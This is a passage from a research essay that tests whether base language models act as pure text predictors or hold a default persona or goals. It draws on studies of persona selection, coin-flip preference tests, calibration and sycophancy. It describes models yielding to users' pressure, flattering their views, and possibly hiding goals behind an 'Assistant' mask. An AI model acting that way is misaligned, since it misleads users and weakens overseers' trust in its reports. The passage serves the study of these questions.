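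Surveys in an unfamiliar format may fail on both counts. Suppose a model treats survey questions and quiz questions as the same sort of text. Quiz questions make up 99% of that text, and their answer is "yes" 40% of the time, while survey respondents say "yes" 70% of the time. The best single prediction for the probability of "yes" is 40.3%, which is right on average for the combined text but about 30 points too low for surveys. A researcher who tested only surveys would report that the model has a strong tendency to say "no".

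Real base models have shown errors at least this large, such as the even split that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on the question about giving birth. The models did not preserve the average in that setting, and defenders of the pure-predictor account can explain why without giving up their claim about ordinary text. Because this explanation is convenient for them, they ought to show that the error disappears when the same question appears in a more common form, such as a conversation or a magazine profile.

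### Rare sentences and impossible ones

Pooling describes errors among a few known answers, but a language model also has to spread probability over an endless number of possible sentences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so nobody can check a model's estimate directly. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got round this by making a language whose probabilities they knew. They trained GPT-2 medium, a network from an early OpenAI family, on 1.5 million sentences of web text, and treated the sentences it generated at a temperature of 0.85 as the language. Then they trained new networks on a million of those sentences and measured the error on 500,000 others:

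$$\mathrm{error}(x) = \ln q(x) - \ln p(x).$$

An error of −0.7 means that the new network gives the sentence about half its true probability.

The networks underestimated the probability of most test sentences. Some of this was inevitable, because the average error on sentences drawn from $p$ is $-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is negative for any imperfect model. The underestimate also grew as sentences became rarer, which is more informative. Rare sentences tend to be long, and small errors add up over many tokens, but LeBrun and colleagues allowed for this and still found larger errors on long sentences than accumulation alone would produce.

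They then trained the networks on more data, in 60 fresh batches totalling 30 million sentences. The error fell at first and then levelled off. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 25.4 for a GPT-2 medium trained on the original million sentences and 21.6 for one trained on 30 million. GPT-2 large, a bigger network, did hardly any better, at 21.3. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain the remaining error, because the network that defined the language was also a GPT-2 medium, so a network of that design could in principle have matched it. Limited data and imperfect optimisation must account for nearly all of that error.

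The missing probability went to scrambled text rather than to common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and scored the 15 million results. The network gave too much probability to the heavily edited sentences and to random strings of tokens, which means it spread probability too evenly over all possible strings. The errors were also worse in versions of the language with lower entropy, where the true probability is concentrated on fewer sentences.

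A sentence's probability alone would not have revealed this. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) used 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese to show that probability is a poor way to separate unrelated grammatical and ungrammatical strings. For example, a grammatical sentence about a pond full of lemonade can be as improbable as a jumbled one about the weather. Only a comparison with the true distribution shows that a model has given the grammatical sentence too little probability and the jumbled one too much.

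These networks were small even for 2022, and 30 million sentences is a tiny fraction of a current base model's training data, so the point at which the error levelled off may have little relevance to current models. LeBrun and colleagues also warn that their language probably has less structure than a natural one. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a way to add structure by deriving a very large probabilistic grammar from real sentences and generating a corpus from it. Researchers can then compare models trained on that corpus with the grammar's exact probabilities.

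A more recent test with a known target suggests that larger networks can nearly stop assigning probability to strings that never occur, at least in a simple language. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), one set of networks learned from arithmetic text in which only 18 answer strings were legitimate. A network with 3.5 million parameters assigned 64.1% of its probability to those strings and the rest to strings that never occurred. A network with 86 million parameters assigned 99.7% to the legitimate strings.

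The same work shows how such errors can look like a character trait. Other networks learned from text in which half the answers were right and half were wrong, so a perfect predictor would give the right answer a probability of 50%. When the wrong answers were random, the larger network gave the right answer 59%, which could be mistaken for a preference for truth. But a small network showed no such preference when the wrong answers all followed one consistent false rule, giving the right answer 48%. Random mistakes are individually rare and hard to predict, and the network underestimated their probability, as in LeBrun's experiment. Measurement can also exaggerate the effect. With ten false rules in the text, the right answer beat a false one in 90% of paired comparisons, although it received only 39% of the total probability.

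Leaked probability could distort opinion data too. Suppose 90% of speakers hold a common view and 10% hold a rare one. A model assigns 85.5% probability to the common view, 7% to the rare view and 7.5% to meaningless replies. If a researcher discards the meaningless replies, the shares become 92.4% and 7.6%. The rare view has lost about a quarter of its share, and the cause is no longer visible in the data. Leakage may also build up as a model generates a long text, since each odd token becomes part of the context for the next.

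### Errors that follow text frequency

Other systematic errors come from using a text predictor for a task in which probability should not matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derive them from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

Suppose a message is encoded by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Only one sentence could have produced the coded message, so the first factor on the right should determine the answer. But an imperfect model only approximates that factor. If its estimate is 100 times higher for the correct sentence than for a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 1,000 times more common in ordinary text, the model will give the wrong sentence 10 times the probability of the correct one.

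The experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 support this prediction. With the common 13-place shift, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Its mistakes were often fluent sentences with little connection to the original. Task frequency also mattered. GPT-4 was right 82% of the time on a one-place shift, 76% on a three-place shift and 2% on a two-place shift. A two-place shift is no harder than the other two, but it is rare in explanations of codes, where shifts of one and three are common (Julius Caesar used three).

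Alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often in web text as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse. Sorting numbers serves as a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. If it had a general difficulty with working backwards, it would also have done noticeably worse in descending order.

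GPT-4's performance doesn't match frequency perfectly. The 13-place shift was by far the most common in the corpus that McCoy and colleagues examined, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three places. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents, which is plausible but hard to check.

Both models had been through post-training, so this is indirect evidence about base models. Still, the effect seems to persist through a good deal of further training. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1, which had learned to reason step by step before answering, did much better on rare tasks. But its accuracy on coded messages ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

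When the input contains no evidence, a model can rely only on its prior expectations. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small instruction-tuned models random strings of letters and asked how far along the alphabet the letters had been shifted. None of the models treated the 26 possible shifts as equally likely. Gemma 3 4B concentrated on one small shift, perhaps because of Caesar's code, while Llama 3.2 3B put more weight on larger ones. An uneven prior can be accurate, since some shifts are more common than others. The disagreement between models is harder to explain by frequency alone, because models trained on broadly similar web text should have similar priors. Differences in their corpora or post-training might be responsible.

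### What the account rules out

Approximation error can distort a model's distribution in opposite directions. If the true split on a question is 90/10, spreading probability too evenly might produce 80/20, while favouring the most common answer too heavily might produce 95/5. Someone who chooses between these two tendencies after seeing the data could explain either result.

Both tendencies should be small on familiar kinds of text. When the text is evenly split between two answers, a 10-point error adds about 0.02 nats to the expected loss each time, a 20-point error about 0.09, and a 40-point error (predicting 90/10) about 0.51. Training should therefore remove the larger errors if such questions are common in the training text and the model can recognise them. The account is wrong if a large lean persists in ordinary columns, conversations and interviews after comparison with the model's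 own corpus, but a lean of a point or two is compatible with it.

Pooling can't exaggerate a difference between groups either, because a pooled prediction always lies between the true rates. If the two kinds of speaker agree 90% and 50% of the time and a model predicts 95% and 40%, pooling is not the cause. Chance might produce this wider gap in one training run, and a corpus full of caricatures could produce it in every run. If the gap is wider than in the corpus and recurs with new seeds, limited capacity of this kind does not explain it.

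The direction of an error should also be predictable from the training text. When a model confuses a rare context with a common one, its answers should shift towards those of the common one, and the shift should reverse if the frequencies in the corpus were reversed. An error that kept its direction after this reversal would count against the account, as would an error that varied with the answer's consequences when nothing in the text explains the variation.

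These restrictions are much weaker for prompts unlike anything in the training text, because errors on such prompts add almost nothing to the training loss. A strange result from a questionnaire with lettered answer options is compatible with almost any amount of approximation error, so it is poor evidence for or against a persona.

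## What a default persona or an agent would predict

A default persona or an agent should produce errors that approximation error can't explain. A strong personality in a base model's text isn't enough to support the persona account, because people have personalities and an accurate predictor of their writing would reproduce them.

### A mixture of speakers

A corpus has many authors, and a predictor never knows for certain which kind of author wrote the text in its prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, write the prediction as an average over hidden sources. For speaker types $k$, a prompt $c$ and a continuation $x$,

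$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\,P(x \mid c,k), \qquad P(k \mid c) \propto P(c \mid k)\,P(k).$$

Here $P(k)$ is the share of the corpus that comes from type $k$, and $P(k \mid c)$ is the weight of that type given the prompt $c$.

Suppose 70% of the posts on a forum come from polite speakers and 30% from blunt ones. Polite speakers reject a certain proposal outright 20% of the time and blunt speakers 80%. Without other evidence, the predicted rate of rejection is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 38%. If the prompt includes the phrase "let's be honest", which appears in 2% of polite posts and 10% of blunt ones, the odds that the speaker is blunt rise from 3:7 to 15:7. The probability of a blunt speaker therefore rises from 30% to 68%, and the predicted rate of rejection from 38% to 61%. A second, independent phrase with the same frequencies raises them to 91% and 75%.

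The model keeps updating in the same way as it generates text, because each blunt sentence it produces is further evidence of a blunt speaker. A base model will therefore tend to settle into one character and keep it until the text ends, even if it has no leaning towards that character. Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for a model that has exactly learned a simplified corpus. The weight on each wrong source shrinks exponentially as the number of examples in the prompt grows, provided the sources are different enough to tell apart.

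Andreas observed the same thing in the network that learned the toy encyclopedia. A simple classifier identified the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time. Although the network was a pure predictor, one could identify a character from its internal state and make it play that character by setting that state.

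### Excess weight on one profile

In this formula, a default persona means that one of the weights $P(k \mid c)$ is too large. *R$^2$A* (2026) splits a model's behaviour into selecting a persona and realising it. Bad realisation makes each character less lifelike, while bad selection, which is what the persona account proposes, produces the wrong mixture of characters.

The persona may start with too much weight. In the forum example, suppose the model multiplies the odds of a polite speaker by four. It then gives blunt speakers a weight of 10%, where the corpus implies 30%. The model's weight on blunt speakers rises to 35% after one blunt phrase, 73% after two and 98.5% after four, while the corpus implies 68%, 91% and 99.6%. A persona of this kind would show in short, ambiguous prompts and disappear once the text had made clear who was speaking.

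*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes something similar in a post-trained model. The researchers took text that the model had written in a role and measured how improbable each token was when the prompt asked only for a helpful assistant. The opening tokens were far more improbable than under the original role prompt, and this gap shrank over the next several dozen tokens. The gap would also shrink for a pure predictor, because the opening tokens provide little evidence about the speaker. It would indicate a default persona in a base model only if it started larger than the mixture of speakers in the corpus implies.

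A second possibility is that the persona makes up a fixed share of every voice, however clear the speaker's identity. If the persona agrees with a statement 90% of the time and always has a weight of 10%, a speaker who should agree 20% of the time agrees 27% of the time, and one who should agree 80% of the time agrees 81%.

Pooling, the failure to tell speakers apart, also distorts voices, but it moves them towards the corpus average. If the average is 60%, pooling raises the first speaker's rate and lowers the second's, while the leaking persona raises both. The evidence for a persona would be stronger if the errors on taxation, religion and animal welfare all fitted one recognisable profile, since a lean on one topic could easily come from a quirk of the corpus.

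If a default persona or an agent explains the leak, the persona's traits should also appear in speakers who are unlike it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models trained on stories about contrasting characters gave the assistant the habits of whichever character resembled it more. The effect also occurred in base models given only a few example dialogues to establish a persona. Traits can therefore spread between similar voices because the model treats them as related. Similarity would be a less plausible explanation if the same trait appeared in both a nurse's and a pirate's dialogue.

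### Dependence on outcomes

An agent's probabilities would depend on what it preferred to happen. One simple way to write this is

$$q(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\,e^{\beta U(x,c)},$$

where $p$ is the honest prediction, $U$ measures how much the model prefers what would follow from writing $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the influence. With $\beta = 0$ the formula describes a pure predictor.

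Suppose a text reports the toss of a fair coin, with one task following heads and another following tails. An accurate prediction gives each side 50%, so an agent's log-odds of heads equal $\beta(U_{\text{heads}} - U_{\text{tails}})$. If the experimenter swaps the tasks, the agent's log-odds change sign. Log-odds that came from a habit of writing "heads" would keep their sign, because the habit depends on the word, not the task.

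The experimenter has to measure the preferences separately, before the test. Otherwise one could choose a $U$ to fit any set of probabilities, and no prediction would follow from calling the model an agent. Even when the preferences are known, a coin-flip prediction undistorted by them may not be exactly 50%, because coins in stories tend to land in ways that suit the plot.

### The persona selection model

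The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, is the most developed persona theory in this debate. According to this theory, a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the finished model behaves. The theory does not settle whether anything besides the Assistant has goals, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on that question.

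At one end, the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, holds that the network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the "operating system" view holds that the network has no goals and only runs the characters, so any goals belong to them. The "router" view, in between, supposes that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which character to show, for instance whichever one keeps the user talking. The system would then pursue the user's attention even if no character wanted it.

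Other views place another character, or a story, between the network and the Assistant. An actor with its own personality might be playing the Assistant, faithfully or not. Or the network might be predicting a novel in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt without planning to.

Marks and colleagues remark that people typically view base models as having no agency of their own, but this is a common opinion, not an experimental result. Their main argument that agency belongs to characters doesn't settle the matter for base models either, because it concerns post-training. They argue that post-training will tend to reuse the network's existing ability to simulate goal-directed people rather than build a new source of goals.

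The router needs post-training, so it can't explain the behaviour of a base model. An implicit author with a taste for certain plots could explain it, but that author would be hard to distinguish from the corpus, since human authors have such tastes too.

### The coin-flip experiment

Marks and colleagues report an experiment similar to the coin test described above. The prompt is a user message that offers two tasks, one for heads and one for tails, and stops right after saying that the coin "came up". The model supplies the next word as part of the user's message, not as the Assistant's answer.

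Earlier tests had identified tasks that Anthropic's post-trained model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer or avoid. The researchers paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five avoided ones. They used each pair twice, for a total of 50 prompts, and swapped which task was assigned to heads so that any general bias toward the word "heads" would cancel out. In one prompt, heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

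The preference recurred across the set of prompts. The base version of the same model typically gave each outcome about 50%, as expected of a predictor trained on text about fair coins. Odds of 88 to 1 correspond to a shift of about 4.5 in the log-odds, and even a shift of 0.5 would have moved the base model from 50% to 62%. The result is good evidence that this base model had no strong leaning towards the tasks the assistant prefers.

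The result is weaker evidence that the base model had no preferences at all. The pairs reflect the post-trained model's preferences, and a base model with unrelated preferences could favor the first task in some pairs and the second in others, which would average out near 50%. The experiment also covers only one base model and one kind of event, for which the right probability is unusually well known.

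The post-trained result is consistent with either a persona or an agent. A network with its own goals could produce it, but so could "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits affect text in other people's voices. The network may also have learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. All three explanations imply that post-training can make predictions outside the Assistant's turn depend on outcomes, a kind of dependence this test did not find in the base model.

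### The Assistant Axis in base models

More evidence comes from the activations of base models, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked post-trained models to play 275 roles, such as bard, consultant and ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main differences between the roles. The largest ran from fantastical characters to professional ones, and the default Assistant was near the professional end. The Assistant Axis is the direction in activation space from the average role to the default Assistant.

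The team also ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on answers the post-trained version had written. The main dimensions were nearly identical in the two versions. They then added the axis from post-trained models to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". As the team added more of the axis, the speakers in the completions more often had supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. They mentioned a religious purpose less often.

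These base models evidently represent a helpful professional, and the representation affects what they write. But a good predictor should have such a representation with or without a default persona, because it has to distinguish a consultant's prose from a ghost's. Andreas's network represented its authors almost perfectly and responded to steering, but without steering it wrote the three types of article in roughly the proportions of its training text.

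Researchers can use the axis to change the weight of one kind of speaker in the mixture, but the persona account concerns the size of that weight when nobody changes it. To measure this, one could count how often an unsteered base model completes "My job is to" with a caring profession and compare that rate with the rate in similar sentences from its corpus. The Gemma comparison used text from an assistant, so it shows how the base model represents an assistant's words when given them as input, but little about the voice the model would produce by default.

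Such representations form very early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. Those directions could still steer the post-trained versions. We would expect them to form early if telling characters apart helps predict text, but this doesn't rule out a default persona.

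### Agreement with the user

Researchers have repeatedly tested base models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes, with conflicting results. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions in which a user described their background and views before asking for an opinion. They found that large pretrained models already agreed with the user and that preference training neither added to the tendency nor removed it, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026).

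The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found this puzzling, because nothing in such a prompt indicates that the Assistant shares the user's views. Nostalgebraist reran the language-research questions on OpenAI's base models and found agreement only slightly above half. Commenters suggested that Anthropic's starting models might not have been true base models and might already have learned to imitate a polite assistant. Perez replied that the models had received no such training, so the difference in results remains unexplained.

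Recent open models fall between these results. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) repeated the opinion tests on philosophy, politics and language research in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Three base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The finished assistants agreed 92% to 94% of the time. The base figures are less certain because base models give more malformed replies, and the team removed unclear replies before a language model judged the rest.

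A pure predictor could easily agree with users 72% of the time. Suppose half of the similar conversations in a corpus are between like-minded people, who agree 94% of the time, and half are between strangers, who agree 50% of the time. The correct prediction is then 72%. Perez's team offered much the same explanation, that people with similar views talk to each other on sites such as Reddit. To show that a model agrees more often than its training text predicts, researchers would have to count how often the second speaker agrees in comparable conversations in that text, and none of these studies included such a count.

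Yao and colleagues placed one sentence before a multiple-choice question and measured how much it changed the log-odds of the option it named. Even "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, made B more likely. Across base and post-trained models, this mention had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. In base models, an opinion from a professor or the user added roughly another unit of log-odds, enough to turn an even split into 73/27.

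The base models also ranked the sources of a claim in nearly the same order as their post-trained versions did, with 196 of 200 comparisons pointing the same way. They gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong, as a predictor should if experts are more often right in its training text. But reliability can't be the whole explanation, because the strongest effect came from a sentence in which a user insisted on an answer.

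The team also let each model answer first and then had the user object, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers, and almost always when they had favored them over the alternative by a wide margin. The released assistants dropped more than half of the correct answers they had favored by only a small margin. A general eagerness to please should have appeared in both experiments. The base models followed claims in the prompt but seldom gave way to a bare objection, which suggests that they were using the claims as evidence.

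How a user objects seems to matter a lot. Yang and colleagues used longer rebuttals, some with arguments and citations. Their base models changed correct answers to wrong ones 59% to 78% of the time, more often than the finished assistants did. Such rebuttals contain apparent evidence, so yielding to them is less clearly sycophantic.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including suggested answers and distracting facts, and found almost no effect on most base models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched from the right answer to the suggested wrong one 11 times, while the post-trained version did so about 5,950 times. These are counts, not rates, so a base model that got fewer questions right to begin with would have had fewer chances to switch. A model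 that always chose the same letter would also hardly ever switch, so a low count alone is not evidence of independence.

Their one exception was Qwen2.5 7B, whose base version switched 5,580 times, more often than its post-trained version. Its developers had used earlier assistant models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this might explain the exception, but could not test it.

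The commenters' suspicion about the first models is reasonable for recent ones. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints, or copies saved during training, from 30 lineages of open models, each a training path that ends in a released model. Each test presented a moral verdict as the model's own, then had the user disagree. In OLMo 3 7B, disagreement raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. That figure rose to 59 points within 2,000 training steps after the developers added data containing instructions late in pretraining. The effect stayed small in Apertus v1 8B until post-training, but K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded to disagreement from its first available checkpoint. Whether a base model looks sycophantic may depend on how much assistant-like text its developers included before they considered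 it finished.

The questions on which models gave in to pressure also changed during pretraining. In most lineages, the questions at one checkpoint were a poor guide to those at the next, once the researchers had allowed for answers that changed without pressure. K2-Horizon was again an exception, and the questions on which it gave in stayed fairly stable in later pretraining. If the tendency came from a settled character, one would expect the model to give in on much the same questions from one checkpoint to the next.

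Post-training appears to strengthen a mechanism that the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that carry a stated opinion towards the answer. These heads exist in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but the ten strongest early heads in the post-trained version have more than twice the effect they have in the base version. Copying information from the context helps predict almost any text, so the mechanism alone is not a sign of flattery.

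### Coherence of values across topics

Agreement with users is an odd trait for a default persona, because the opinions it produces change with each user. A persona with its own values should express similar values in many settings. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested consistency with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They compared a model's answers to related questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. Their measure of inconsistency is zero when the answer distributions are identical and about 0.46 when a model completely reverses its answer to a question with two options.

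On American topics, the base version of Llama 3 70B had an average inconsistency of 0.12, compared with 0.19 for the post-trained version and 0.29 for people. A model that answers every question 50/50 has an inconsistency of zero but expresses no values, so these figures don't show that base models have firmer values than people do. The comparison with people is also uneven. A person gives a single answer, so changing from yes to no counts as a complete reversal, while a model that moves from 55% to 45% has hardly changed its distribution.

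Differences between topics are more informative. The human participants and the post-trained model were very consistent on some topics and very inconsistent on others. The post-trained Llama 3 scored about 0 on women's rights and 0.4 on euthanasia. The base version scored about 0.1 and 0.2 on these topics, and between 0.07 and 0.20 on every topic. This uniformity is hard to reconcile with strong convictions on particular subjects, and may mean that the content of the questions had little influence on the answers.

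*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions. Agreeing would be left-wing for some of the statements and right-wing for others, so the identical answers did not amount to a consistent political position.

Later work did not find that base models are always more consistent than post-trained ones. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared the political stances of three base models and their post-trained versions across several prompts. Post-training raised agreement between prompts from 57% to 62% for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 61% to 50% for Gemma 3 12B and slightly for Qwen2.5 14B. The post-trained versions also gave many more neutral answers (22% for Gemma, up from 3%). With neutral and unsure answers excluded, post-training raised Qwen's agreement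 from 63% to 70%.

Base models' activations show some coherence. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that sentences which score high on a direction for moral value also tend to score high on one for grammatical correctness, and that moral and economic value are related in a similar way. These relationships could reflect a general sense of what is good, but a model with no preferences about conduct, grammar or bargains could also learn them from English, which uses "good" and "bad" for all three.

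The default-persona account predicts one profile across topics, so a model's position on gun control would indicate its position on taxes. Consistency within a single topic would not be enough to establish a persona. Santurkar and colleagues found that the group davinci matched best changed from topic to topic, which is evidence against a single profile. Even a base model that leaned the same way on every topic might only be reproducing its training text. To rule that out, researchers would have to subtract the corpus's position on each topic before looking for a profile.

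## Calibration of answers in base models

To find a single political profile in a base model, researchers need to know the corpus's position on every topic, and they seldom do. Factual questions avoid this problem because researchers can mark the answers right or wrong. These questions also test the pure-predictor account. If the account is right, prediction training should remove a mismatch between confidence and accuracy wherever the correction is easy to learn.

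### From tokens to meanings

A model is calibrated on tokens if the tokens it gives a probability of 70% come next 70% of the time. This is enough for its answers to multiple-choice questions to be calibrated, because each answer is a single letter. Open questions are harder because the probability of an answer is spread over all the ways to word it. For example, a model might give the capital of Australia as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra".

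Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They reduce each answer to a short form, with a fixed rule or a second language model, and group the answers that have the same meaning. They measure confidence as the share of answers in the largest group.

Suppose 20 of the 50 answers are "Canberra", 15 are longer sentences that name Canberra, 12 name Sydney and 3 name Melbourne. The most common wording makes up only 40% of the answers, but 35 answers name Canberra, so the model's confidence in Canberra is 70%. We can't tell from one question whether 70% is the right figure, so we need, say, 200 questions on which the largest group had a share of about 70%. The model is calibrated if that group is right on 140 of them, and overconfident by ten points if it is right on only 120.

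This confidence applies to one wording of the question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, note that paraphrasing a question can change a model's distribution of answers considerably. They found that one answer to each of six paraphrases predicted whether the model was right better than six answers to one wording did. A model can still be calibrated on each wording, just as two weather forecasters can give different chances of rain tomorrow and both be calibrated in the long run. But if the model's confidence in Canberra changes with the wording, a calibrated 70% is not a settled degree of belief.

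### Why prediction training should produce calibration

The argument of Nakkiran and colleagues starts from a simple change to a model's answers. Multiply the probability of every answer $z$ in the largest group $G$ by the same factor, then rescale:

$$\tilde p(z) \propto p(z)\,e^{\tau(c)\,\mathbf{1}[z \in G]}.$$

Here $c$ is the group's share, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[z \in G]$ is 1 for answers in the group and 0 for all others. Because $\tau$ depends on $c$, one can lower the model's confidence where it is 70% and leave it alone where it is 90%. Among the questions with confidence $c$, a small change in $\tau$ from zero alters the average loss at the rate

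$$\left.\frac{dL}{d\tau}\right|_{\tau=0} = c - \mathrm{acc}(c),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(c)$ is the share of those questions on which the largest group is right. If confidence is 70% and accuracy 60%, the slope is 0.10 and a negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. If the two are equal, the slope is zero, and no other value of $\tau$ does better because the loss is convex in $\tau$. A model is therefore calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, which is local loss optimality for this family of adjustments.

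This step is a theorem that holds for any way of grouping the answers. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove a looser version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if the adjustments could reduce its loss only slightly. As with other small errors, removing the last few points of overconfidence reduces the loss very little, so training may leave them in place.

The next step is the conjecture that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. A related, simpler claim has been proved. If small networks can express a set of adjustments, then minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves nothing for those adjustments to improve. Training practice also gives the conjecture some support. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past the point where held-out loss starts to rise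 in order to improve accuracy, and some of their classifiers are badly overconfident. The conjecture has to hold for the kind of question being tested as well as for the whole corpus, so the model must be able to recognise that kind of question.

An adjustment that is easy to describe may still be hard to carry out, because a language model writes one token at a time. To lower the share of Canberra answers, it has to change the probability of the first token, before there is any answer to classify. The change needed at each token is

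$$\tilde p(z_i \mid z_{<i}) \propto p(z_i \mid z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\bigr],$$

where $g_i$ is the probability that an answer beginning with the tokens up to $z_i$ will end up in the largest group. Lowering 70% to 60% requires $e^{\tau}$ to be about 0.64. If every answer that opens with "Canberra" belongs to the group, the probability of that opening falls by a factor of 0.64. "Sydney" never leads there, so its factor is 1. "It's" could lead to either city, and if it leads to Canberra 70% of the time, its factor is 0.75.

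So the model needs to estimate which answers each opening is likely to lead to. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, a small circuit added to the model can make the adjustment. They do not prove that training would produce the resulting model.

These steps suggest a conjecture, useful as a rule of thumb, that a base model should be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers before writing anything. It doesn't need to predict which answer is correct. The rule covers only the confidence in the leading answer. Getting the probability of every possible answer right would require a far larger family of adjustments, too large for training to learn efficiently.

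### What the experiments found

The team tested this in more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two trivia sets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two mathematics sets, GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems). Every prompt began with five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after reasoning step by step.

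Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Those with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which the team used as a proxy for scale. Limited capacity led the small models to get fewer answers right, but their confidence was correspondingly lower. The model that pooled two kinds of speaker similarly stayed calibrated. Earlier studies did find that calibration improves with size on multiple-choice questions, possibly because small models have more trouble with lettered options.

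These results concern short answers. Over long passages, errors accumulate and the model's entropy drifts from its loss on human text, as Cao (2025) describes in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*.

Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, but calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they had to answer at once. Suppose a model attempts a word problem 50 times. It reaches the correct answer, 18, in 24 attempts, and various slips lead it to different wrong numbers in the other 26. The most common answer is 18, but its share is only 48%. If this happens on most problems, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is close to 50%. The model could lower its loss by shifting probability towards 18, but to do so from the first token it would have to predict the result of a calculation it has not yet done.

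The underconfidence also depends on how one measures confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) measured the probability of the final answer token after the reasoning was complete, and found it high in nearly every attempt, with little variation. Once a chain of reasoning has arrived at 17, "17" is almost certain to be the next token, even if other chains arrive at 18. The same model could therefore seem overconfident when judged by that probability and underconfident when judged by how often each answer appears across attempts.

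### Testing whether a model can foresee its answers

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the rule of thumb more directly. They sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question from a base model, then trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the frozen model, to produce only the final answers directly from the question. If the model normally reasons step by step, the adapter had to reproduce the spread of its final answers, including wrong ones, without the reasoning. They measured the adapter's remaining error on 2,000 held-out questions as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own distribution. This error shows how hard that distribution is to predict.

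The experiment covered five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three styles of answer. Across the 15 cases, the harder the distribution was to predict, the worse the calibration. The adapter was trained without correctness labels, so it could not have learned calibration from them.

However, most of the badly calibrated cases involved step-by-step reasoning, and anything else peculiar to that style would have produced much the same correlation. When the smallest model answered in full sentences, it did no reasoning, yet its distribution was hard to predict and its calibration was poor. This is stronger evidence for the rule, but it is a single case from one family of models and one set of problems.

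### Where overconfidence enters

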